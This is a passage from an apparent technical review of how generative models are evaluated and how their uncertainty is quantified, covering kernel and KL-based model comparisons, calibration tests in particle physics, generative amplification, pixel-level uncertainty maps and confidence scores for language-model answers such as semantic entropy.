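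A narrower Gaussian kernel detected the rotation reliably for music and audio but not for images, and one that was too narrow missed the shift. A test that combines many kernels detected the rotation in at least 90% of runs for every kind of data but took about 16 times as long to compute. It still missed some other changes, such as the loss of half of one cluster when that loss barely moved the mean.

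MMD has no natural scale, so a value of 0.002 means little by itself. *PTED* (2026) describes the same problem for energy distance, a related measure, and uses a permutation test to turn the distance into a p-value. But the test checks whether the two distributions are identical, and for practically every generative model they are not. In Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's ten comparisons of models and datasets, nearly every test rejected equality. Developers usually want to know how large the difference is, which the p-value doesn't measure.

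### Absolute distances in high dimension

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence needs neither a kernel nor a feature network. If the real data have density $p$ and the model has density $\hat p$, it is

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P) = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P}\left[\log \frac{p(Y)}{\hat p(Y)}\right].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the real data from the model is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the model rules out something that occurs in the real data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with the same means and covariances as the features of the real and generated images, so the analyst needs to estimate only those means and covariances. Without that simplification, the analyst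 has to compare the full distributions.

For the KL divergence, the difficulty is $p(Y)$, which nobody knows. Estimating a density at a point requires data near that point, and in high dimension almost all data points are far apart. Gao, Sun and Su (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, cite a result that the best possible error for the KL divergence, in the worst case, shrinks only as $n^{-2/d}$. The bias of the usual estimate of the squared Wasserstein distance shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. At these rates, halving the error multiplies the required sample as follows:

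| Dimension $d$ | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 50 | 34 million times | $10^{15}$ times |
| 3,072 | $10^{462}$ times | $10^{925}$ times |

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Real images are far from the worst case, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related, but even an effective dimension of 50 would make it hopeless to estimate the Wasserstein distance accurately. An ordinary confidence interval does not help either, because the estimated squared distance varies approximately normally around its own average, which is not the true value. As with FID, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

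### The unknown term cancels in a comparison

Gao and colleagues therefore compare two models. The KL divergence of model 1 splits into two parts:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P_1) = \mathbb{E}_P[\log p(Y)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log \hat p_1(Y)].$$

The unknown density $p$ appears only in $\mathbb{E}_P[\log p(Y)]$, which is the same for every model. Subtracting the divergence of model 1 from that of model 2 removes it:

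$$\delta = \text{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P_2) - \text{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P_1) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log \hat p_1(Y) - \log \hat p_2(Y)\right].$$

This relative score is positive if model 1 is closer to the data. To estimate it, the analyst computes the log-likelihood ratio, $\log \hat p_1(Y_i) - \log \hat p_2(Y_i)$, for each of $n$ real data points and takes the mean $\hat\delta$. If $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the ratios, the usual interval for a mean is $\hat\delta \pm z\sqrt{\hat V/n}$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% or $1.645$ for 90%. The error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension if the variance is finite and the data points are independent. The data should also be new to both models, since a model that has memorised them would look closer than it is.

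Suppose we classify photographs only as outdoor or indoor scenes. In a collection of real photographs, 70% are outdoor scenes, and two models generate outdoor scenes 60% and 50% of the time. The log-likelihood ratio is $\log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182$ for an outdoor scene and $\log(0.4/0.5) = -0.223$ for an indoor one. A sample of 1,000 real photographs with 700 outdoor scenes gives a mean of 0.061 and a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.072. This mean matches the difference between the two models' KL divergences, 0.0216 and 0.0823, but we can calculate it without knowing either divergence.

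The KL divergence is an $f$-divergence, meaning it has the form $\int f(p/\hat p)\,\hat p$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Gao and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, it is the only $f$-divergence for which the difference between two models' divergences reduces to an average, over the real data, of a quantity computed from the models alone. The proof relies on the fact that only the logarithm turns ratios into differences. For the chi-squared divergence, $\int p^2/\hat p - 1$, the difference is $\mathbb{E}_P[p(Y)(1/\hat p_1(Y) - 1/\hat p_2(Y))]$, which still contains the unknown $p(Y)$.

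Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's fit to a text, is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token, so the relative score ranks language models much as perplexity does. The relative score usefully adds a confidence interval. Because the interval uses differences between the two models on the same texts, it removes the variation that comes from some texts being harder for both models.

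### Simulations, images and text

Gao and colleagues first tested their intervals on ten-dimensional normal distributions, where they could calculate the true relative score. In 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 data points each, the nominal 90% intervals contained the true score close to 90% of the time. When they instead estimated the two KL divergences or the two Wasserstein distances separately and subtracted one from the other, coverage was often near zero because of bias. For samples of fewer than about 50, or for very skewed ratios, they recommend using an Edgeworth expansion to correct the normal approximation.

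They then compared image generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The main comparison concerned DDIM, a diffusion sampler that removes the noise in a chosen number of steps. With 50 steps its FID was 4.67, and with 100 steps it was 4.16. The relative score of the 50-step version against the 100-step version was −17.02, with an interval from −17.40 to −16.63. This is a 90% interval, although a misprint in the figure caption gives its coverage as 0.1. The other models, all compared with the 100-step version, include a normalizing flow and a variational autoencoder, two older types of image generator:

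| Model | FID | Interval for the relative score | Interval for relative KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 50 steps | 4.67 | −17.40 to −16.63 | −0.0002 to 0.0002 |
| DDIM, 20 steps | 6.84 | −39.91 to −38.70 | −0.0026 to −0.0015 |
| Normalizing flow | 83.26 | −147,889 to −118,431 | −0.078 to −0.072 |
| Variational autoencoder | 175.68 | −8,556 to −8,422 | −0.161 to −0.154 |

Gao and colleagues describe their results as consistent with FID. The two agree for the three versions of DDIM but not for the older models. The autoencoder is far closer to the data than the flow by relative score, but far worse by both FID and KID.

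A score of −17.02 means that a typical real image is about 25 million times less likely under the 50-step version, a difference of only 0.008 bits for each of the image's 3,072 numbers. The narrow interval shows that this difference is not an accident of which test images were used, but it does not show that anyone would notice it.

For text, the paper compares versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on lines from Wikipedia articles. Larger versions were closer to the data. The smallest version was about 70 nats (units of natural logarithm) per line further from the data than the largest, and the second largest was 13 nats further. For a copy of the largest model stored at lower numerical precision, the confidence interval for this gap ran from −0.002 to 0.008, which includes zero and rules out a gap anywhere near those between model sizes. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow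 if they treat lines from the same article as independent.

The method extends to answers given a question by averaging $\log \hat p_1(Y \mid X) - \log \hat p_2(Y \mid X)$ over pairs of questions and reference answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Mistral-7B scored 0.18 nats below Llama3-8B, and the older model OPT-1.3B scored 7.1 nats below Llama3-8B. Their F1 scores, which measure how well the words of a model's answers match the reference answers, were 36 for Llama, 12 for Mistral and 7 for OPT. The models rank in the same order on both measures, but Mistral is almost level with Llama by relative score and has only a third of its F1 score.

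### What a relative score leaves open

An interval for the relative score $\delta$ shows which model is closer to the data but not how close either one is, since two good models could have the same $\delta$ as two bad ones. Because KL divergence is never negative, the comparison does give a lower bound on the worse model's distance from the data. The 50-step version of DDIM, for example, must be at least about 17 nats from the target distribution. Comparing it with better models could raise that bound, but no number of comparisons would give an upper bound.

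The method also requires densities. A developer with an open language model can compute the probability of any text, but commercial services usually do not report it for text that the user supplies. Some image generators have no density that can be computed, and Gao and colleagues leave diffusion samplers with random steps to future work. For DDIM, they run the sampler backwards from each real image to approximate the noise that would have produced it. In a simulation, they multiplied the reconstructed noise by random errors. Coverage was 89% with errors of 1% and fell to 46% with errors of 5%. The interval from −17.40 to −16.63 accounts for the choice of test images but not for errors in the densities.

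### Likelihood and image quality

A more basic objection is that a model can assign high likelihood to real images and still produce poor ones. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, compared two diffusion models on CIFAR-10. One, EDM, aims at realistic images and the other, VDM, at high likelihood. Likelihood is given here in bits per number in the image, where lower is better:

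| Model | Bits per number | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 |
| Merged model | 2.63 | 2.01 |

The gap of 0.57 bits is about 1,200 nats per image, roughly 70 times the gap between the two versions of DDIM. VDM is much better by KL divergence, yet its FID is more than four times as high. Esfandiari and colleagues explain that likelihood is very sensitive to fine pixel detail, while how an image looks depends mostly on its overall structure.

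A generator can have a better relative score than another even when almost all its outputs are noise. If random noise replaced 99% of the 100-step DDIM sampler's outputs, every real image would keep at least 1% of its former density, so the KL divergence would rise by at most $\log 100 = 4.6$ nats. By relative score, this generator would still beat the 50-step version by about 12 nats. For text, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that perplexity alone can also mislead in comparisons of diffusion models, because it doesn't measure how quickly they produce good samples.

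Likelihood can reveal failures that FID misses. A model that only reproduced its training images would look perfect to a viewer and could achieve a low FID, but it would give new real images zero probability, so its KL divergence would be infinite. Gao and colleagues consider this sensitivity to omissions an advantage where rare cases matter. FID doesn't measure human judgement either, and Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberate distortions improved the FID while making the images worse.

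The merged model uses EDM while the image is still very noisy and VDM for the last, almost invisible noise. It matches the better model on both likelihood and FID, so neither has to be sacrificed for the other. A perfect model would have the best possible score on both, but imperfect models can fail in different ways, and the two measures weight those failures differently. Even a narrow relative KL interval is therefore weak evidence for choosing a model to produce attractive pictures. It is better suited to uses where the probabilities themselves matter, such as data compression or spotting unusual cases.

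### Comparing models from samples alone

Kernel tests can also compare two models, and they need no densities. With $X_1$ and $X_2$ as outputs of the two models, the term that involves only real data cancels here too:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,\hat P_1) - \text{MMD}^2(P,\hat P_2) = \mathbb{E}\,k(X_1,X_1') - \mathbb{E}\,k(X_2,X_2') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X_1,Y) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X_2,Y).$$

The KL divergence is thus the only $f$-divergence with this kind of cancellation, but other distances also allow an ordinary confidence interval for comparing two models. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, built a test on the difference between the models' distances from the real data. The test compares both models with the same real sample and accounts for the resulting correlation, which gives it more power than splitting the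 sample in two. A follow-up, *Fast Non-Parametric Tests of Relative Dependency and Similarity* (2016), found that the test's choices among models of handwritten digits agreed with likelihood.

In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, kernel intervals had valid coverage but detected differences less often than the relative KL interval. Gao and colleagues also cite the CIFAR-10 result, where the KID interval for 50 and 100 steps contains zero, as evidence of lower power. This evidence is less convincing than the simulations because KID and KL measure different things, and the true difference in KID is unknown and may be tiny. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's experiments also show that KID's kernel can miss real changes even with thousands of images.

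A test that needs only samples also works for closed models, and for text if the kernel can compare strings. Researchers have used such tests to check which model a provider is serving. The result still depends on the kernel. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski recommend that anyone who reports a kernel distance also state the sample size and which changes the kernel can detect at that size. When two models are compared, this information would help a reader judge whether an interval around zero reflects similar models or an insensitive test.

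## Simulations with a known truth: uncertainty from training the model

The intervals for comparing two image generators treat each trained generator as fixed. A developer who trained the same network again, on another sample of photographs or from a different random start, would get a slightly different model. Fit uncertainty is how much such models would differ. Here, each repetition means training a new model, and coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value.

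Checking such coverage requires the true distribution and many independent training sets, which are rarely available with real data. In a simulation, researchers choose the distribution, so they can draw as many training sets as they like, fit a model to each, and count how often the stated uncertainty covers the actual error.

*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026), a review for physicists, describes a substitute for a known truth. The analyst generates several datasets from the same model and checks that the intervals cover the variation among them. A badly trained model repeats its mistakes in every dataset, so this check cannot detect them. Held-out real data can reveal these mistakes, but a large amount is needed, and people often use a generative model because real data are expensive.

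### A correct model that fails the test

Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, began with a simple case in which they fitted a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation to training samples from a standard normal distribution. They drew ten training samples at each of three sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points) and tested each fitted model on 100 fresh samples from the true distribution at each test size.

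The usual test checks whether the test data come from exactly the fitted model. This hypothesis is a point null because it allows only one distribution. The fitted models passed when the test sets were small. The test began to reject them once the test set was about as large as the training set, and it rejected them decisively with still larger test sets.

With 1,000 training points, the fitted mean typically misses the true mean by about $1/\sqrt{1000} = 0.032$. A test set of a million points gives the true mean to within about 0.001, so the error is easy to detect. The point null implies that the difference between the test mean and the fitted mean has variance $1/n_{\text{test}}$, but the actual variance is $1/n_{\text{train}} + 1/n_{\text{test}}$. A 5% test of the mean alone would therefore reject a model of the correct type 17% of the time when the training and test sets are the same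 size, and 85% of the time when the test set is 100 times larger.

Models with more parameters can fail a test with fewer test points. Badaracco and colleagues show that a correctly specified model with $P$ parameters has, after training, an expected KL divergence of about $P/(2n_{\text{train}})$ from the truth if $P$ is small compared with $n_{\text{train}}$. The most powerful test could start to detect this difference with about $n_{\text{train}}/P$ test points. Practical tests usually need more.

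A composite null hypothesis instead states that the data come from one of the models that training variation might plausibly have produced. For the mean, this amounts to using the variance $1/n_{\text{train}} + 1/n_{\text{test}}$. When a null hypothesis is true, the median p-value should be 0.5. With the composite null, the median stayed close to 0.5 up to the largest test set, which had a million points, 1,000 times as many as the smallest training set. This is only a partial check, because a test with the correct median could still reject too often at the 5% level.

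### Building fit uncertainty into the test

For a single normal distribution, textbook formulas describe the fit uncertainty. Badaracco and colleagues developed a method called SIGMA that extends the idea to Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of normal distributions and can approximate complicated shapes in a few dimensions. It has six steps:

1. Fit the mixture to the training data. In two dimensions, a mixture of 64 normal distributions has 383 free parameters.
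2. Calculate how the log-density at each point responds to a small change in each parameter. These derivatives give the Fisher information $F$, which measures how precisely data determine the parameters. The estimation errors then have a covariance matrix of about $F^{-1}/n_{\text{train}}$.
3. Let the fitted model $\hat p$ move within this uncertainty. If $v$ is a shift of the parameters in standard errors and $\Phi(x)$ is the change in log-density per unit of shift, the null family is $g_v(x) \propto \hat p(x)\,e^{v \cdot \Phi(x)}$. A penalty of $\lVert v \rVert^2/2$ discourages implausibly large shifts.
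4. Define an alternative that can also raise or lower the density locally, using 500 overlapping bumps spread over the model's range.
5. Fit both versions to the test data. The test statistic is twice the improvement in penalised log-likelihood that the bumps bring, so it measures only what a plausible shift of the parameters cannot explain.
6. Simulate the statistic under the null to obtain a p-value. A quick version draws parameter errors from the normal distribution in step 2. A bootstrap version draws new training sets from the fitted model and refits the mixture each time, which also captures fits that end at a different solution.

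The method was tried first on a two-dimensional distribution with two peaks along one axis and a long tail along the other, and then on jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce in a collider. Physicists look for unusual jets by comparing data with a model of the ordinary background, so an error in the model can look like a discovery. Badaracco and colleagues used a neural network to compress each jet into four numbers and fitted mixtures to the ordinary jets. Nobody can write down the true distribution of these numbers, so they used two million simulated jets in its place, half for training and half for testing.

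All training sets had 100,000 points. The table shows roughly how large a test set could be before the median p-value moved away from 0.5:

| Test | Two-dimensional simulation | Jets, with at least 256 components |
|---|---|---|
| Point null | 10,000 | below 10,000 |
| Composite null, quick version | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Composite null, bootstrap | at least 200,000 | 20,000 |

The gain is large in two dimensions and smaller for jets, where even the bootstrap version fails before the test set is as large as the training set. A mixture of 256 components in four dimensions has 3,839 parameters, and Badaracco and colleagues suspect that 100,000 jets are too few to estimate them well. A mixture of 128 components did worse because it was too simple to fit the data. Fit uncertainty does not cover that error, which would remain even with unlimited training data.

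The bootstrap version can also be too lenient. When the bumps were much narrower than the spread of the data, its median p-value rose above 0.5, because the refitted mixtures contained small spurious peaks that the real data lacked.

### Why ensembles of neural networks fell short

The formula in step 2 doesn't work for neural networks because they have too many interchangeable parameters. Badaracco and colleagues therefore trained 512 normalizing flows, each on a different resample of the training data, and combined up to 128 of them into a weighted sum. Under the composite null hypothesis, the weights in this sum could vary, but the networks were fixed.

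In two dimensions, 128 flows worked well, with a median p-value of about 0.43 at 200,000 test points, where the quick version of SIGMA had already failed. With 32 flows, the test rejected the model by 100,000 points. For jets, allowing the weights to vary made no visible difference, and the test firmly rejected even the ensemble of 128 at about 20,000 points. Reweighting the networks does little to restore a sharp peak if they all blur it.

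The comparison is slightly unequal because a full bootstrap would have required too much computation to retrain the whole ensemble for every simulated experiment. But this does not explain the result for jets, since SIGMA's quick version was still close to calibrated at 20,000 points.

### Thirty models from the same data

Ensembles can also show how much a measure of quality depends on luck in training. *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, by Morales, Jurie and Fadili, defines model uncertainty as the variance of a distance over random starts $\theta$:

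$$U_{\text{model}} = \operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big[D(P, \hat P_\theta)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution and $\hat P_\theta$ is the model trained from start $\theta$. The total uncertainty also includes the variation from measuring the distance with finite samples.

The experiment used points in the plane, arranged in eight clusters around a ring. For each of four network sizes, Morales and colleagues trained 30 diffusion models on 10,000 points. They measured each model with a precision-recall curve. Precision is high when the generated points are realistic, and recall is high when they cover the full variety of the real data. At each level of recall, they drew a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the 30 precision values.

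The bands were narrower for networks with two or four processing blocks than for those with one or eight. The four-block network had significantly higher precision than the two-block one along 44% of the curve, although this figure comes from many separate tests without a correction for their number. With fewer training points, down to 2,500, the curves were lower and the bands were wider.

The bands describe the spread of individual training runs, although the paper calls them 80% confidence intervals. Training 1,000 models would locate the edges of a band more precisely without making it narrower. With 30 models, the lower edge depends mainly on the three or four worst runs. The models in each ensemble also shared one training set. Diefenbacher and colleagues explain that an ensemble that varies only the random start captures only the uncertainty due to that start. To capture the effect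 of the sample, each model would need new or resampled training data.

The toy dataset consists of points in a plane, where distances are easy to interpret. For images, the curves would depend on a choice of features, as FID does. The larger networks also trained for longer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of network size.

### Can generated samples be worth more than the training data?

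Simulating particle collisions from physical laws is slow, while a generative model trained on some simulated collisions can quickly produce millions more. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, argued from simple examples that these extra events can add statistical precision beyond the training sample. Physicists call this amplification. They measure it by the factor

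$$G = \frac{n_{\text{equiv}}}{n_{\text{train}}},$$

where $n_{\text{equiv}}$ is the number of real events that would describe the true distribution as well as an unlimited number of generated ones. In an example with 100 training points in *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), fitting a curve of the right form gave a factor of five. A generative network was worth fewer than 300 real events, however many it generated.

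Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, give an example simple enough to calculate by hand. The truth is a standard normal distribution, and the model is a normal distribution with the correct standard deviation and a mean estimated from the training data. The share of events between 0 and 0.5 can be estimated by counting training events in that range or by generating unlimited events from the model. Using the model is as precise as counting real events in a sample about 70 times the size of the training set. This factor depends heavily on the range. The same calculation gives 6.6 for events between 1 and 1.5, and 1.6 for events above zero.

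Sceptics reply that a model cannot create information. Badaracco and colleagues, citing work by Matchev and others, stress that all generated events come from a model fitted to one finite sample and so reflect that sample's random fluctuations. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) bases the same point on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source. On this account, a generator helps by smoothing the data, which reduces random variation but adds some bias, and generating more samples cannot remove the remaining error.

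The two sides are mostly compatible, because amplification is measured against a simple count of the training events, not against the best possible analysis of them. In the example by Bahl and colleagues, the extra precision comes from knowing that the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knew this could calculate the share directly from the training mean, without generating anything. Diefenbacher and colleagues similarly note that fitting a parabola to ten data points locates its minimum far better than taking the lowest point does, but that generating more points from a model first would not be expected to improve the fit.

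The sceptics are right about ordinary error bars. Suppose an analyst estimates the mean from 1,000 real events, generates a million more from the fitted model, and treats them as real. The nominal 95% interval for the mean extends only 0.002 on either side, but the fitted mean is typically off by 0.032, so the interval contains the true mean about 5% of the time.

The smoothing helps only if the true distribution is smooth. *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo* (2026) argues that this assumption holds for certain collider calculations, where theory rules out any structure finer than peaks of known width. Diefenbacher and colleagues accept amplification for well-understood simulations but not for experimental measurements, which may contain features nobody has anticipated.

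Realistic tests give mixed results. Bahl and colleagues trained networks on about 500,000 simulated collisions that produced pairs of top quarks. Across all features of the events, the two best networks had an amplification factor of about 0.1, so however many events they generated, their output was worth only about 50,000 events from the original simulation. Within one narrow range of high energies, the best network reached a factor of about 2. Amplification therefore depends on the quantity and the region, and a developer cannot apply one factor to everything a model generates.

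Estimates of the factor made without a large set of real events are uncertain. *Calibrating Bayesian Generative Machine Learning for Bayesiamplification* (2024) proposed deriving the factor from the fit uncertainty that a network estimates, and one of Bahl and colleagues' methods does the same. In one four-dimensional simulation, this method gave 2.8 when the true factor was 1.3.

### What uncertainty about one image can mean

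The simulations so far have provided a true distribution to compare with, but a single generated picture of a dog has no correct version, so an interval around it has no true value to contain. Diefenbacher and colleagues note that coverage is hard even to define here, because a generative model cannot produce the "same" sample several times.

If the starting noise is fixed, the image depends only on the model, and one can ask how much each pixel would change under other plausible models, such as the same network trained on another sample. The answer is useful only if those models turn the same noise into roughly the same picture. If one model produces a dog and another a cat, the pixels will differ everywhere, even if both pictures are excellent.

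The comparison is easier when the model transforms an existing image. *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026) studies networks that change the apparent stain of a tissue slide. The researchers trained ten networks independently, gave them the same slide, and calculated the variance of their outputs at each pixel. This variance shows where the networks disagree, but low variance does not guarantee accuracy, since all ten could make the same mistake.

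Some maps of pixel variance show the spread of one trained model's output distribution, not the uncertainty from training it. *Uncertainty-Aware Crack Growth Forecasting via Conditional Denoising Diffusion Models for Phase-Field Fracture* (2026), for example, runs a single trained model from different starting noise and maps the variation among its predictions. The map was stable after about ten runs, but a model trained on other data might produce a different one.

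Training many image generators takes a lot of computation, so Bayesian methods approximate the other plausible models. A common choice, the Laplace approximation, treats some of the network's weights as normally distributed around their trained values. According to *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026), measures based on the variance of samples mix uncertainty about the weights with the random noise of generation. The paper's method follows one sequence of denoising steps and tracks only the effect of uncertain weights.

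Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, use a single network. In flow matching, a network specifies a velocity for each pixel value, and following these velocities from time 0 to time 1 turns noise into an image. Their method, UA-Flow, also trains the network to predict the typical size $\sigma_t$ of its own velocity error. The variance of a pixel value starts at zero, because the noise is fixed, and changes at each time step $\Delta t$:

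$$\operatorname{Var}[x_{t+\Delta t}] \approx \operatorname{Var}[x_t] + (\sigma_t\,\Delta t)^2 + 2\,\Delta t\, J_t \operatorname{Var}[x_t].$$

The number $J_t$ measures how strongly the pixel's velocity responds to a change in the pixel. Suppose the variance is 0.01, $\sigma_t$ is 0.5 and the step is 0.1. The new error adds 0.0025 to the variance. If $J_t = 2$, existing errors grow and add another 0.004, so the variance becomes 0.0165. If $J_t = -2$, existing errors shrink and subtract 0.004, so it becomes 0.0085.

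The formula treats the errors at successive steps as independent, although a poorly trained network probably makes similar errors at neighbouring steps. This assumption makes the total depend on the number of steps. With $\sigma_t$ constant at 0.5, fifty steps add 0.005 in new errors, while a hundred add 0.0025. The maps are therefore better for ranking images and regions than for giving a range for a pixel's value.

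### Does filtering by uncertainty improve the samples?

Lao Beyer and Karaman generated 100,000 images for each of three datasets and removed the most uncertain 10% to 50%. Precision rose and recall fell, so the remaining images were more realistic on average but less varied. FID improved on the two versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but got worse on CIFAR-10, where it was already low.

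The same trade-off appeared when they used the predicted uncertainty to steer generation. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, FID improved from 23.1 to 18.8, precision rose from 0.50 to 0.53, and recall fell from 0.66 to 0.64. On CIFAR-10, FID worsened from 2.1 to 2.4.

One reason for the loss of variety is that the uncertainty score tends to be high for unusual images as well as bad ones. Across small patches of the generated images, uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.46 to 0.61 with distance from the nearest real patches, and 0.40 to 0.61 with a measure of rarity. Filtering by this score would therefore remove some faithful pictures of rare subjects along with the failures.

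BayesDiff, an older method that uses the Laplace approximation, had weaker correlations with distance, from 0.13 to 0.51. Lao Beyer and Karaman had to adapt it from diffusion models to flow matching, so it may work better on diffusion models.

To check calibration against a known answer, they added noise to real photographs, had the model reconstruct them, and compared the errors with the predicted variances. When the model started halfway between noise and image, the average calibration error was 0.13, and a correction fitted afterwards reduced it to 0.007. But this tests reconstruction, and the original photograph is only one of the pictures that could fit a noisy version. The test does not establish coverage for an image generated from pure noise.

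A robot's actions can be judged by their results. In 1,000 attempts at a task called Push-T, a robot controlled by a flow-matching model succeeded 62.7% of the time. Among the 122 attempts whose uncertainty score stayed below a strict threshold, it succeeded 91% of the time. The score was clearly related to success, but using this threshold would mean abandoning 88% of the attempts, most of which succeeded.

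## Experiments on the probability attached to a single answer

A chatbot user has one answer to one question and wants to know how likely it is to be correct. Someone watching a robot push a block can see whether it succeeded and compare the result with the uncertainty score, but a chatbot user usually cannot check an answer this way. Researchers attach several different numbers to such an answer and call most of them "confidence".

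### Four numbers for the same answer

Suppose a model answers the question about the capital of Scotland with "It is Edinburgh". Four numbers are in common use:

1. The probability of the exact text is the product of its token probabilities. If the model writes "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" half of the time and "It is Edinburgh" 40% of the time, this number is 0.4.
2. The generation frequency is the share of samples with the same meaning, which is 0.9 here.
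3. P(True) comes from a second prompt, which shows the model the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The analyst divides the probability of the token "True" by the total for "True" and "False".
4. The stated percentage is the number that the model writes when someone asks how likely the answer is to be correct.

The probability of the exact text is usually the least informative of these measures because, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* points out, it also depends on wording and length. The generation frequency removes the effect of wording but still describes only the model's output distribution. P(True) and the stated percentage address correctness, but they are also outputs of the model, produced in response to a different prompt.

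Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish scores for a question from scores for a question-answer pair. All four numbers above are scores for a question-answer pair. The best-known score for a question is semantic entropy.

### Semantic entropy and the errors it misses

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. The analyst samples $k$ answers, groups them into semantic classes with shares $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and calculates

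$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{m} p_c \ln p_c.$$

If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1 between three meanings, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed, and it would be $\ln 10 = 2.30$ if they all differed. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by $\ln k$ to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.35 here. The entropy is the same whichever of the three meanings is correct. The entropy is also an estimate. If 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 were the model's true frequencies, batches of ten samples would give an entropy about 0.1 too low on average, because rare meanings often fail to appear.

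The usual way to group answers is to ask a second model whether each of two answers follows from the other. If the second model wrongly merged the classes of 7 and 2, the entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.33. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 merged pairs and found that 8% were clearly wrong. Sampling more answers does not simply average out such mistakes. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) proves that, even when the second model's error rates are known, the pattern of errors across pairs of meanings affects how fast the best possible estimate of the entropy improves with more answers.

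Semantic entropy became widely known in 2024, when Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* in *Nature*. They evaluated it by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. They claimed success only for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and not for errors that a model repeats.

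Later tests show how much this restriction matters. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for incorrect ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. A model that has learned a popular mistake repeats it with little variation. Larger samples don't fix this. In *Anchor and Check*, the entropy of ten answers detected errors no better than the entropy of five.

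### Asking other models

If a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, another model may still answer "Canberra". Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score on this idea. Let $s$ be the similarity in meaning between two answers, from 0 to 1. They calculate

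$$\text{AU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{self}}, \qquad \text{EU} = \bar{s}_{\text{self}} - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{TU} = \text{AU} + \text{EU} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{cross}},$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{self}}$ is the average similarity between two answers from the model under test, and $\bar{s}_{\text{cross}}$ is the average similarity between its answers and those of the comparison models. The letters stand for aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty. Suppose the model always answers "Sydney", 80% of the other models' answers are "Canberra" and the rest are "Sydney", and $s$ is 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise. Then AU is 0, while EU and TU are 0.8.

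The main experiments used five open models of similar size from different companies. Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so that the total number of answers was equal. Averaged over models, TU had a higher AUROC than AU on all ten tasks, with a gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

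The practical gain from using TU instead of AU was smaller than these figures suggest. When the models declined to answer the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty scores, accuracy on the rest was 66.9% with TU and 64.9% with AU on HotpotQA, and 64.0% with either score on TriviaQA. EU, which measures disagreement between models, was worse by itself than AU at selecting reliable answers on TriviaQA and several other tasks.

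Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement was most informative for questions with a single correct answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ a great deal, so disagreement about a summary is weak evidence of an error. They also warn that models trained on similar data may share their mistakes. If every comparison model answers "Sydney", EU is zero. The choice of comparison models is therefore part of the score's definition, and a different choice can change its value.

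### Three tasks with three different probabilities

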